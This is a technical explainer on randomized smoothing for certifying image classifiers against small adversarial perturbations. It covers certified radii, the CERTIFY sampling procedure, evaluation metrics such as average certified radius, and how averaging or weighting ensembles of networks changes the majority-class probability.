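# Ensembles and variance reduction for randomized smoothing

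## How randomized smoothing certifies a classifier, and what the base classifier contributes

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers, mostly for images, whose answers provably stay the same when someone alters the input by less than a computed distance. An ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, labels many copies of one image, each with different random noise added, and the system returns the most common label. The more one-sided the count, the larger the distance. The base classifier is usually a neural network, but it can also be an ensemble, meaning several networks that together give one answer.

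Randomized smoothing defends classifiers against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Networks with high accuracy on ordinary test images are vulnerable to such changes, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked good in experiments. The failure of one attack does not prove that others will fail. A certified defence, such as randomized smoothing, proves that no perturbation below some size changes the answer. Randomized smoothing measures size by the L2 norm, the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, treating each as a list of pixel values. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by its full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255.

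### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an input x, drawing an independent value for each coordinate with standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier f is most likely to return for the noisy input. The probability that f returns that class is the majority-class probability, p_A.

Earlier researchers had already derived guarantees for this construction, but with radii smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can support. Write p_B for the probability of the runner-up class and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot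 change within

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, substituting 1 − p_A for p_B gives the simpler form R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is positive whenever p_A exceeds one half.

Given only that f returns class A with probability p_A on the cloud of noisy points around x, the proof finds the smallest probability A can have when the cloud is shifted by a perturbation δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis testing, the worst f returns A on exactly those points that the shift makes relatively rarest. For Gaussian noise, these points lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that f, the probability of A after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). For example, if σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.8, a perturbation of length 0.2 can lower the probability of A to about 0.67 at worst.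 At a length of about 0.42, the probability can reach one half and the guarantee ends.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight. For every perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed prediction changes. Better analysis of the same two probabilities therefore cannot enlarge the radius. A larger radius requires learning more about f, raising σ, or raising p_A.

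*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) uses more information about f by assuming a limit on how fast its output changes as the input moves. Raising σ lowers accuracy, because the noise destroys the content of the image along with the perturbation. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' classifier at σ = 0.25 classified 67% of test images correctly and had a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. At σ = 1.0 it classified only 44% correctly, though it could now certify a radius of 3.0 on 12%. Ensembles change p_A without changing σ or the theorem.

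### The CERTIFY procedure

Nobody can compute p_A exactly when f is a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, with a procedure they call CERTIFY.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the most frequent class as a guess at the majority class.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies, run f on each, and count the votes for the guessed class.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, a failure probability α of 0.001.
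4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs a fresh draw because a class is more likely to be picked in step 1 when chance inflates its count, so reusing those votes would tend to overstate p_A. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm, because CERTIFY can return a class whose true probability is below one half only when the lower bound fails, which has probability at most 0.001.

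Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. Each noisy copy is an independent yes-or-no trial, so the number of votes for the guessed class follows a binomial distribution. The bound is the value of p at which the probability of getting at least the observed number of votes is exactly α. At any smaller p, that probability would be below α. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, so the stated confidence holds at every sample size. With 80,000 votes out of 100,000, the bound is about 0.796, which gives a radius of 0.41 at σ = 0.5.

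CERTIFY sets p_B to 1 − p_A, so it abstains on some inputs that the two-class formula can certify. Delattre and colleagues point out that the two-class formula can work even when p_A is below one half. With p_A = 0.4, p_B = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, it gives a radius of about 0.15, where CERTIFY would abstain. But the two-class formula needs bounds on several probabilities at once, and splitting the allowed failure probability across all 1,000 ImageNet classes loosens each bound. Delattre and colleagues also criticise earlier work for splitting it incorrectly.

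The guarantee has two limits. It ensures that the prediction stays the same near the input, but not that it is correct, so a smoothed classifier can be certified on an input it misclassifies. It also applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, whereas in daily use the majority is approximated with far fewer votes. Cohen and colleagues do this with a second procedure, PREDICT, which abstains when the vote is too close. With 100 noisy copies, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, against 110 seconds for CERTIFY, and abstained on 12% of images; with 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker who cannot change the ideal classifier's answer may still be able to make the vote close enough that PREDICT abstains.

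### Poor estimates and poor base classifiers

A certified radius can be small because too few votes were used to estimate p_A, or because p_A itself is low. The table below separates these two effects at σ = 0.5. Its figures follow from the formulas above if the vote count equals its expected value.

| True p_A | Radius if p_A were known exactly | Radius from 100,000 votes | Radius from 1,000 votes |
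|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1.91 | 1.23 |

When p_A is 0.8, going from 100,000 votes to infinitely many would add about 0.01 to the radius, while a better base classifier with p_A of 0.9 would add 0.22. Over most of the range of p_A, 100,000 votes remove nearly all the estimation error, and the remaining limit on the radius comes from the base classifier.

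When all n votes agree, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the top-class probability is α^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The largest radius CERTIFY can report with these settings is therefore about 3.81σ, or 1.91 at σ = 0.5, even for a base classifier that returns the same class everywhere and so has an infinite true radius. Increasing n to a million raises this cap only to 4.35σ, or 2.17. The cap is why plots of certified radii fall abruptly to zero at some distance.

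Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, compared the two remedies using the same number of network evaluations for each. They fitted a statistical model to the outputs of 50 small networks on one image and computed the average radius that CERTIFY would report from 1,000 noisy copies. Replacing one network with an ensemble of 50 raised this radius by 191%, while giving the single network 50 times as many noisy copies raised it by 28%. These figures come from a model of one image, and the gap depends on the starting value of p_A. It is widest for inputs near a decision boundary and closes as p_A approaches 1, where the number of votes limits the radius. Their measurements on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, agree with this. For the same number of evaluations, extra votes for a single network brought marginal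 gains at most radii, and beat the ensemble only at radii too large for the smaller vote count to certify. The summary by ETH SRI, the Zurich research group where the work originated, adds that extra votes reveal more of the model's existing robustness but do not increase it.

### Certified accuracy, average certified radius and four ways of training

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r, so it falls as r grows. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified inputs as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r.

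Researchers use both measures to compare ways of training the base classifier. A network trained only on clean images tends to do badly on noisy ones, so it needs some adaptation to noise. Gaussian training, which Cohen and colleagues used, adds noise at level σ to the training images and otherwise trains as usual. SmoothAdv, from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), attacks the smoothed classifier during training and trains on the resulting perturbed images. *MACER* (2020) directly maximizes an approximation of the certified radius, without an attack. Consistency training, from *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), penalizes the network when its predictions differ across noisy copies of the same image.

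*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives results for all four on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The accuracy columns are percentages.

| Training | ACR | Accuracy at r = 0 | at r = 0.5 | at r = 1.0 | at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 19.2 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
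| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 |

Every method that achieves a higher average certified radius (ACR) than Gaussian training has lower certified accuracy at radius zero. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the shape of Φ⁻¹. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an input's radius, as much as raising it from zero to 0.76, and an input contributes nothing while its p_A is below one half. A method can therefore gain ACR by raising p_A on easy images while neglecting hard ones. To show this, they changed Gaussian training to discard hard training images partway through, sample easy ones more often and search for noise that still fooled the network on them. This gave an ACR of 0.760 at σ = 0.5, higher than any published method in their comparison.

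Rankings by ACR can also flip with the number of votes. Sun and colleagues consider a balanced two-class problem at σ = 1 and compare a classifier that always returns the same class with one that returns the right class on 90% of noisy copies of every input. The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 votes per input (0.565 against 0.544), the 90% classifier has the higher ACR with 100 votes (0.756 against 0.750), and the constant classifier stays ahead from 200 votes on. They recommend dropping ACR and reporting either the best certified accuracy at each radius or the whole distribution of p_A over the test set. Much of the work on ensembles reports ACR, so its gains should be checked against certified accuracy at both small and large radii. ACR figures are comparable only at the same σ, vote count and failure probability.

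### Why an ensemble can serve as the base classifier

Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers any deterministic or random function f, whatever its architecture or training. Its one condition is that the base classifier must be a fixed function of the noisy input. This condition is implicit in the proof, which compares f on noisy points around x with *the same* f on noisy points around x + δ.

An ordinary ensemble meets the condition because its members and their weights are the same for every input, and it assigns each noisy image one class. CERTIFY can therefore count its predictions exactly as it counts a single network's. The failure probability needs no correction for the number of networks, since each noisy copy still yields one vote.

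The certificate requires the base classifier to be one fixed function. A system that inspects the clean image x to choose which network to run, or how much weight each gets, does not meet this requirement. It might choose differently at x + δ, and the p_A measured at x would then describe a different function from the one in use. Making the same choice from the noisy copy is safe because the choice is then part of one fixed function. Tuning the noise level to each input causes a similar problem. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a counterexample to one such method, in which the reported radius is invalid because the tuned σ, and therefore the prediction, can change inside that radius.

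The usual way to combine the members is soft voting. Each of the k networks produces a numerical score for every class, and the ensemble averages the scores and returns the class with the highest average:

f̄(x) = (1/k) · (f¹(x) + … + fᵏ(x)).

Horváth and colleagues average the networks' raw scores, before softmax converts them to probabilities, and weight every network equally. This soft voting keeps information about how strongly each network favors a class, which a majority vote discards. Suppose three networks give "cat" scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 3.5, and "dog" scores of 2.3, 2.0 and 1.0. Two of the three score "dog" higher, but the averages are 2.43 for "cat" and 1.77 for "dog", so soft voting returns "cat". The networks all process the same noisy copy of the input, and averaging can raise p_A because it evens out some of the scatter that the noise causes in their scores.

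Every member has to process every noisy copy, so computation grows in proportion to k. CERTIFY uses 100,100 forward passes per image with one network and just over a million with ten. In Horváth and colleagues' timings, certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card took 4.12 hours with a single 110-layer network and 41.2 hours with ten, or about five minutes per image. Fifty 20-layer networks took about as long as the ten large ones. Training time also grows with k. Training one 110-layer network took 1.74 hours with Gaussian training, 3.31 with Consistency training, and between 27.5 and 103 with SmoothAdv, depending on the settings.

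## Averaging networks trained from different random seeds

The simplest ensemble consists of copies of one network design, trained by the same method on the same images but from different random seeds. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the noise on the training images. Networks that differ only in their seeds reach similar accuracy but give somewhat different scores to the same image, and averaging the scores removes part of this variation. Horváth and colleagues calculated how much it removes. In their analysis, p_A rises as the ensemble grows, up to a ceiling that depends on how similarly the members respond to the same noise.

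### Clean scores and perturbation effects

Horváth and colleagues analyse one image x at a time. They write the scores that a network gives to a noisy copy, x + ε, as a sum of two parts:

f(x + ε) = y_c + y_p.

The clean part, y_c, is the network's scores on x without noise. It depends on the training seed but is the same for every noisy copy of x. The perturbation part, y_p, is the change that noise causes in those scores, so it differs between noisy copies.

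Across many seeds, the clean part y_c varies around an average c, the scores a typical network of this kind gives x. The analysis assumes that the perturbation part y_p averages zero, because a network is roughly linear near x, so noise in one direction raises a score about as much as the opposite noise lowers it. It also assumes that the two parts vary independently, since y_c comes from training as a whole and y_p from the network's behaviour near x.

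A network's answer depends only on the differences between its scores, so the useful quantity is the classification margin, the majority class's score minus a rival's score. The network returns class A when its margin over every rival is positive. The mean margin over rival i is c_A − c_i. Each of the two parts adds a variance of the form

V = s_A² + s_i² − 2ρ · s_A · s_i,

where s_A and s_i are the standard deviations of the two scores and ρ is the correlation between them. The last term is there because noise that lifts both scores together leaves the margin where it was. If both standard deviations are 1 and ρ is 0.8, V is 0.4, whereas independent scores would give 2. The total variance of the margin is V_c + V_p.

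### How much variance averaging removes

Soft voting averages the members' margins along with their scores, so the ensemble has the same mean margin as a single network, and only the variance changes. Take one of the two parts and suppose that the margins of any two members have covariance ζV, with ζ between 0 and 1. (This follows if the covariance between two networks' scores has the same pattern across classes as the covariance within one network, scaled down by ζ.) The variance of an average of k quantities is the mean of the k² entries in their covariance table. Here k entries equal V and the other k(k − 1) equal ζV, so the averaged margin has variance

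V(k) = V · (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

The ratio V(k)/V can also be written as ζ + (1 − ζ)/k. All members share a fraction ζ of the variance, which averaging cannot reduce. The remaining fraction, 1 − ζ, is private to each member and shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Averaging three members removes two thirds of this private variance, five removes 80% and ten removes 90%. As k grows, the ratio tends to ζ.

The formula is older than randomized smoothing. In a 1999 book chapter, *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, Tumer and Ghosh studied how far a classifier's boundary between two classes is from the best possible boundary, and how many extra errors result. Averaging N classifiers with unbiased, uncorrelated errors divides the extra errors by N. If the errors are unbiased but correlated, averaging multiplies the extra errors by the same factor as above. Tumer and Ghosh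 averaged over a population of inputs, while Horváth and colleagues fix one input, because a certified radius is computed for a single input from noisy copies of it.

A two-class example shows how variance affects the radius. Suppose that, over the noise, every member's margin is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and that ζ is 0.5. A normal margin with mean m and standard deviation s is positive with probability p_A = Φ(m/s), so the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) equals σ · m/s.

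| Members | Standard deviation of the margin | p_A | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.50σ |
| 3 | 1.63 | 0.73 | 0.61σ |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.75 | 0.67σ |
| 50 | 1.43 | 0.76 | 0.70σ |
| unlimited | 1.41 | 0.76 | 0.71σ |

Half of the attainable gain comes from the first two extra networks. Going from ten members to fifty multiplies the number of forward passes by five and adds 0.03σ.

In this model, averaging multiplies every input's radius by the same factor, the square root of k/(1 + ζ(k − 1)), regardless of the input's mean margin. This factor cannot exceed 1/√ζ.

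| Correlation ζ | 3 members | 10 members | 50 members | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 3.16 | 7.07 | none |
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

These factors apply to the true radius. CERTIFY can return a radius of at most about 3.81σ from 100,000 votes, so an input that already has a radius of 3.5σ gains only 0.31σ from a factor of 1.35, instead of the 1.2σ given by the formula.

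With more than two classes, the majority class must outscore every other class on the same noisy copy, so p_A is the probability that all its margins are positive at once. Averaging can then certify inputs that a single network cannot, as well as enlarge existing radii. Suppose there are two other classes, and class A's margins over them are independent, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. A single network returns A with probability 0.69² ≈ 0.48, so CERTIFY abstains. Averaging ten members with ζ = 0.5 raises this probability to 0.75² ≈ 0.56, which is enough for a radius of about 0.16σ.

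A negative ζ would push the ratio below 1/k. Horváth and colleagues leave that case out. Because a variance cannot be negative, ten equally correlated members cannot have a correlation below −1/9.

### The correlations of real networks

The last row of the second table is closest to measurement. Horváth and colleagues estimated both correlations from 50 ResNet20s (20-layer networks), trained with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 and evaluated on one randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image. They took the median ratio of the covariance between two networks to the covariance within one, and found ζ_c ≈ 0 for the clean parts and ζ_p ≈ 0.82 for the perturbation parts. A later comparison in the same paper gives ζ_c = 0.0051 and ζ_p = 0.8519.

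Networks trained from independent seeds are independent draws from the same training procedure, so on a fixed image the deviations of their clean parts from the average c should be nearly uncorrelated. Errors that all the networks make because they share training images and an architecture are part of c and do not count as correlation. The perturbation parts are correlated because all the networks process the same noisy copy of the image. Noise that makes a cat look more like a dog to one network tends to do the same to the others. The summary by ETH SRI describes ζ as "a small constant", which fits only the clean part.

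Averaging ten networks removes 90% of the variance from the seeds but only about 16% of that from the noise.

### What is random once the networks exist

CERTIFY runs on networks that are already trained, so for a given ensemble the seeds and clean scores are fixed, and p_A is a probability over the noise alone. In their model, Horváth and colleagues add V_c and V_p and use the total to find the probability of class A, so their probability averages over both the noise and the seeds that training might have used. They then put this single probability into the formula for the number of votes that CERTIFY would count. The two probabilities can differ greatly, and they lead to different explanations of why averaging helps.

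Suppose the mean margin is still 1 and the standard deviation still 2, but the seeds account for 3 of the 4 units of variance and the noise for 1, with ζ_c = 0 and ζ_p = 0.82. When both kinds of randomness are pooled, a single network has a p_A of 0.69 and a radius of 0.50σ. Averaging ten networks reduces the variance from 4 to 1.14, which raises p_A to 0.83 and increases the radius by 87%, to 0.94σ.

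With the seeds fixed, a network from an average seed has a margin with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 over the noise, so its radius is 1.00σ, twice the pooled figure. An ensemble of ten networks whose average margin is also 1 has a standard deviation of 0.92 and a radius of 1.09σ. This 9% gain comes entirely from reducing the perturbation part of the variance.

The seeds still matter in another way. A single network's mean margin on this image varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 1.73, so 28% of seeds produce a network whose majority answer is wrong. For an ensemble of ten the standard deviation is 0.55, and only 3% of ensembles are wrong. Averaging over seeds makes the answer on a given image depend much less on the seed, but it does not by itself increase the average radius. Counting wrong answers as zero, the average radius over seeds is 1.30σ for single networks and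 1.10σ for ensembles of ten, because some seeds give this image a very large margin, and averaging reduces the very large margins as well as raising the very low ones.

The same caution applies to the word "variance", which in this literature can also refer to sampling error. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) cites ensembles as a means of reducing variance and states that it "also" aims to reduce the variance of Monte Carlo sampling. Monte Carlo variance describes the sampling error in the vote share, which has a standard deviation of √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n) for n votes, and not the variance of the margin. Ensembling reduces this error slightly, as a by-product of its larger effect on p_A. With 1,000 votes, a rise in p_A from 0.69 to 0.75 lowers the standard deviation from 0.0146 to 0.0137.

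### A lower bound without the normal distribution

The calculations so far assume normally distributed margins. Horváth and colleagues also give a bound that needs only the means and variances. It rests on Chebyshev's inequality, by which any random quantity falls t or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/t². Rival i can beat class A only if the margin drops from its mean, c_A − c_i, to zero or below. With s_i(k) for the standard deviation of the averaged margin, this is a departure of t_i = (c_A − c_i)/s_i(k) standard deviations. Adding up the probabilities for all rivals gives

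p_A ≥ 1 − Σ s_i(k)² / (c_A − c_i)², with the sum over all classes i other than A.

Averaging lowers each s_i(k) without changing any mean margin, so the bound can only rise as the ensemble grows. This holds for any distribution of scores, normal or not, provided that every mean margin is positive.

The size of the gain in p_A depends on the assumption that the margin is normal. In the example with mean margin 1 and standard deviation 2, the lower bound on p_A without that assumption is 1 − 4 = −3 for one network and −1 for an unlimited ensemble with ζ = 0.5. Both bounds are useless because they are negative, while the normal calculation gives p_A = 0.69 for one network and 0.76 for the ensemble. In the two-class case, the bound exceeds one half, and so gives a radius, only when the mean margin is more than 1.41 standard deviations. At that point, a normal margin already gives p_A = 0.92.

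Further from the decision boundary, the bound becomes useful but remains loose. With mean margin 4 and standard deviation 2, it gives 0.75 for one network and 0.86 for ten, which correspond to radii of 0.67σ and 1.09σ. If the margins are normal, the true radii are 2.00σ and 2.70σ. The bound gets looser with more classes because the sum has one term for each rival. On ImageNet, with 999 rivals, it is far below zero even when class A leads each by ten standard deviations.

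Horváth and colleagues observe that the bound approaches 1 quadratically as the standard deviation falls. Adding networks to the ensemble does not bring the bound all the way to 1, because the variance of the margin levels off at ζ_c · V_c + ζ_p · V_p.

### When the average favours the wrong class

Averaging helps only when the correct class has a positive mean margin. Averaging concentrates the margin around its mean, so if the mean is negative, the correct class wins fewer noisy copies. With a mean margin of −1, a standard deviation of 2 and ζ = 0.5, the correct class wins 31% of noisy copies for a single network, 27% for three members and 25% for ten. The smoothed classifier returns the wrong class in each case, and its certified radius for that class grows from 0.50σ with one network to 0.67σ with ten.

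Averaging loses no certified accuracy on such an image if the single network was also wrong, but it can when some seeds give the correct answer. With the earlier split of 3 units of variance from the seeds and 1 from the noise, but a mean margin of −1, 28% of single networks answer correctly and only 3% of ensembles of ten do. The effect is reversed when the mean is positive, so an ensemble gains accuracy on images that most seeds get right and loses it on images that most seeds get wrong. Which group is larger among the difficult images depends on the training method and the noise level. In Horváth and colleagues' experiments, accuracy at radius zero usually rose, but ensembles of ten SmoothAdv networks on CIFAR-10 lost a fraction of a percentage point at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0.

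Tumer and Ghosh's older theory splits a classifier's boundary error into variance and bias, a systematic offset that averaging many noisy fits would not remove. The extra error is proportional to the variance plus the squared bias. Averaging N uncorrelated classifiers divides the variance by N, but it only averages their biases, and the result need not be smaller than any one of them. If averaging divides the bias by z and both terms contribute about equally, the extra error falls by a factor of z² or N, whichever is smaller. Networks that differ only in their seeds have the same systematic error on a given image, so z is 1. Tumer and Ghosh suggest using larger networks than the task seems to require to keep the bias low, and averaging them to reduce the variance.

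### Fifty networks against fifty times as many votes

The pooled model gives a 191% gain for an ensemble of 50 and a 28% gain for 50 times as many votes. Horváth and colleagues took the average c and the spread of the clean scores from the 50 ResNet20s on the one image. They estimated the covariance of the perturbation part by subtracting the clean scores from the noisy ones, and used the correlations of about 0 and 0.82. Assuming normal distributions, they computed p_A for each ensemble size as the probability that all nine margins are positive. From p_A they derived the distribution of radii that CERTIFY could report, whose mean is the expected radius. More members shift this distribution towards larger radii, while more votes for one network mostly narrow it.

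The two percentages roughly determine p_A. At 1,000 votes and a failure probability of 0.001, a 28% gain from 50 times as many votes fits a p_A of about 0.70 for the single network. A 191% gain then corresponds to a p_A of about 0.91 for the ensemble. If the runner-up were the only rival, this increase in p_A would require the standard deviation of the margin to fall by about 60%. Averaging can reduce the standard deviation of the perturbation part by only 9%, however many members there are, because its correlation between members is 0.82. Most of the fall must therefore come from averaging over seeds, which by this estimate account for about four fifths of the variance of a single network's margin.

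The 191% is therefore a gain over a hypothetical network that changes its seed with every noisy copy. An actual network from an average seed would have a larger radius on that image, and an ensemble would improve it by much less than 191%. Consistent with this, Horváth and colleagues' ensembles increased the average certified radius over whole test sets by at most 21%.

Yet the higher measured gains also exceed the 10% that a correlation of 0.82 allows in the two-class model. That correlation comes from one image and may be lower on others. The two-class model also leaves out inputs like the one with two rivals above, where averaging raises p_A above one half and turns an abstention into a certificate. Both probably contribute to the higher gains, but the paper does not separate their effects.

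### Tests of the assumptions

To check the model, Horváth and colleagues ran the 50 ResNet20s on 100 images, with 1,000 noise draws for each, and compared the observed scores with normal distributions of the same mean and variance. They judged the agreement excellent at σ = 0.25 and good at σ = 1.0. They based this on plotted curves and covariance tables, and report no formal test of fit.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the perturbation part averages to zero. At σ = 0.25 the mean changes in score caused by the noise were clustered tightly around zero. At σ = 1.0 they were spread much more widely, and the observed perturbation effects departed noticeably from the model. If a network's score curves over the range of the noise, opposite noise vectors do not change it by opposite amounts, and its average over the noise differs from its value on the clean image. To a second-order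 approximation this shift grows with σ², so it is 16 times as large at σ = 1.0 as at σ = 0.25, while the linear effect of the noise is only four times as large. The noise also covers a fairly large neighbourhood of the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noise vector has length 14 at σ = 0.25 and 55 at σ = 1.0, while certified radii are mostly below 3.

Defining the clean part as the network's average scores over all noisy copies of x, instead of its scores on x itself, avoids the problem. The perturbation part then has mean zero by definition, and in the tests it closely matched the normal model at both noise levels. The variance formulas still hold. This definition also suits the smoothed classifier better, because a trained network's p_A depends on where its margins lie on average over the noise. Horváth and colleagues kept the first definition in their main text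 because it is easier to picture.

A test at σ = 0.25 supported the assumption that the clean and perturbation parts are independent. Their covariances were very small under the first definition and zero under the second. The zero was guaranteed, because deviations from an average never covary with that average. It also does not establish full independence, since networks with larger mean margins might still have scores that scatter more under noise, and this would not show up in the covariance. The ratio (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k requires only zero covariance, but the calculation of p_A, which assumes normal distributions with a common variance, also requires the scatter to be the same for all networks.

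Horváth and colleagues tested the last assumption, that one number ζ can describe the relation between any two members, on all 1,225 pairs of the 50 networks at σ = 0.25. Across the ten classes, the covariances between two networks looked nearly the same as those within one network scaled by 0.0051 for the clean part and 0.8519 for the perturbation part. Networks that differ only in their seeds are the most favourable case for this assumption because they have the same expected scores and variances, unlike members of unequal quality or from different training methods.

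## Learning the weights of an ensemble

An equal-weight average gives the weakest member of an ensemble as much influence as the strongest. This does little harm when the members differ only in their seeds, but it can matter when they differ in size or quality. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020), Liu, Feng and colleagues proposed fitting the weights to data, in a method called SWEEN (Smoothed WEighted ENsembling). Horváth and colleagues credit this paper as the first to combine ensembles with randomized smoothing.

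Learned weights had already appeared in certified ensembles that do not use smoothing. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) introduced RobBoost, which adjusts the weights one coordinate at a time to maximize a guaranteed lower bound on the ensemble's classification margin, and so optimizes the certificate directly. This is harder with randomized smoothing because the certificate depends on a count of votes, and a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change any votes. SWEEN instead optimizes an ordinary classification loss.

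### How SWEEN fits the weights

Each of the k members turns a noisy image into a list of class probabilities. The ensemble's probabilities are a weighted average,

f_ens(x) = w₁ · f¹(x) + … + w_k · fᵏ(x),

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. SWEEN places no restriction on how the members are trained. Once they are finished, Liu and colleagues freeze them, add noise to a set of images, and choose the weights that minimize the cross-entropy. For one noisy image, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the ensemble gives the correct class. On CIFAR-10 they used 2,000 held-out images for the fit. Held-out images matter here because a network that has memorized its training images gives them inflated probabilities, and a fit on those images would reward the memorization.

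Fitting the weights is much easier than training a network. There are only k − 1 free numbers, and the cross-entropy is a convex function of them, so any local minimum is also the global one. On each noisy image, a member's ratio is the probability it gives the correct class divided by the probability the whole ensemble gives that class. At the best weights, this ratio averages exactly 1 for every member with a nonzero weight, and any member whose ratio averages less than 1 has a weight of zero. The ratio can be large only where the ensemble gives the correct class a low probability, so a member's weight comes mainly from images that the rest of the ensemble classifies poorly.

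### Smoothing an average and averaging smoothed networks

Suppose that smoothing means averaging the class probabilities over the noise. Then the order of the two averages does not matter. Writing E for the average over the noise ε,

E[w₁ · f¹(x + ε) + … + w_k · fᵏ(x + ε)] = w₁ · E[f¹(x + ε)] + … + w_k · E[fᵏ(x + ε)].

Smoothing the ensemble gives the same result as smoothing each member and then averaging, an identity Liu and colleagues use in their analysis. The radius formula still applies because the Neyman–Pearson argument works for any function with values between 0 and 1, not just yes-or-no votes.

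The identity implies that an ensemble smoothed in this way cannot have a higher ACR than its best member. Let q be the noise-averaged probability of the correct class, and take the radius as σ · Φ⁻¹(q), or zero if q is below one half. The ensemble's q is a weighted average of the members' values, and the radius is a convex function of q, so the ensemble's radius on any image is at most the weighted average of the members' radii. The same bound therefore holds for ACR over a test set. The two-class formula leaves a little room for improvement, because members may have different runners-up. If two members each give the correct class 0.45, and one gives 0.5 to "dog" and 0.05 to "deer" while the other does the opposite, both are wrong alone, but their average gives 0.45 to the correct class and 0.275 to each rival, for a radius of about 0.24σ.

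CERTIFY instead counts one vote per noisy copy, for the class with the highest average. Taking the highest class is not a linear operation, so the two orders no longer give the same result. Suppose there are two classes and three equally weighted members. On every noisy copy, one member gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other two give it 0.45. Each member gives the 0.9 equally often.

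- Each member alone votes for the correct class on a third of the copies, so each smoothed member returns the wrong class.
- Each member's noise-averaged probability is 0.6, and so is the ensemble's, which corresponds to a radius of 0.25σ.
- The ensemble's average is 0.6 on every single copy, so it wins every vote. Its p_A is 1, and CERTIFY returns its maximum radius of 3.81σ with 100,000 votes.

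The same effect can also hurt the ensemble. If the lone member gives 0.1 and the others 0.55, each member wins two thirds of the copies, but the ensemble averages 0.4 and loses every copy. Ensembles' gains under CERTIFY come from the voting step, where the identity does not hold.

Votes also allow tighter estimates than probabilities, because the Clopper–Pearson bound applies only to yes-or-no outcomes. Probabilities need a bound for averages of numbers between 0 and 1, usually Hoeffding's inequality. With that bound, 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 2.52σ at a failure probability of 0.001.

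### What the theory says about the best weights

Liu and colleagues state their theory in terms of a γ-robustness index, which is the average of γ(r) over the distribution of images. Here r is an image's certified radius, and γ is a chosen function that assigns a value to each radius. If γ(r) = r, the index is the ACR. If γ(r) is 1 when r is at least some fixed value and 0 otherwise, the index is the certified accuracy at that value.

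Their first result is that, if enough members are drawn at random from a distribution over networks, then with high probability some choice of weights brings the ensemble's index within any chosen tolerance of the best that mixtures of such networks can reach. The result requires γ to be Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is limited, so that a small error in the radius causes only a small error in the index. The ACR meets this condition, but certified accuracy at a fixed radius does not, because its γ jumps from 0 to 1. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp would satisfy the condition.

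The other result concerns finding those weights. It assumes a surrogate loss that is easy to minimize and whose minimum gives a nearly optimal index. With enough members and enough data, the weights that minimize this loss on the training images give an ensemble close to the optimum.

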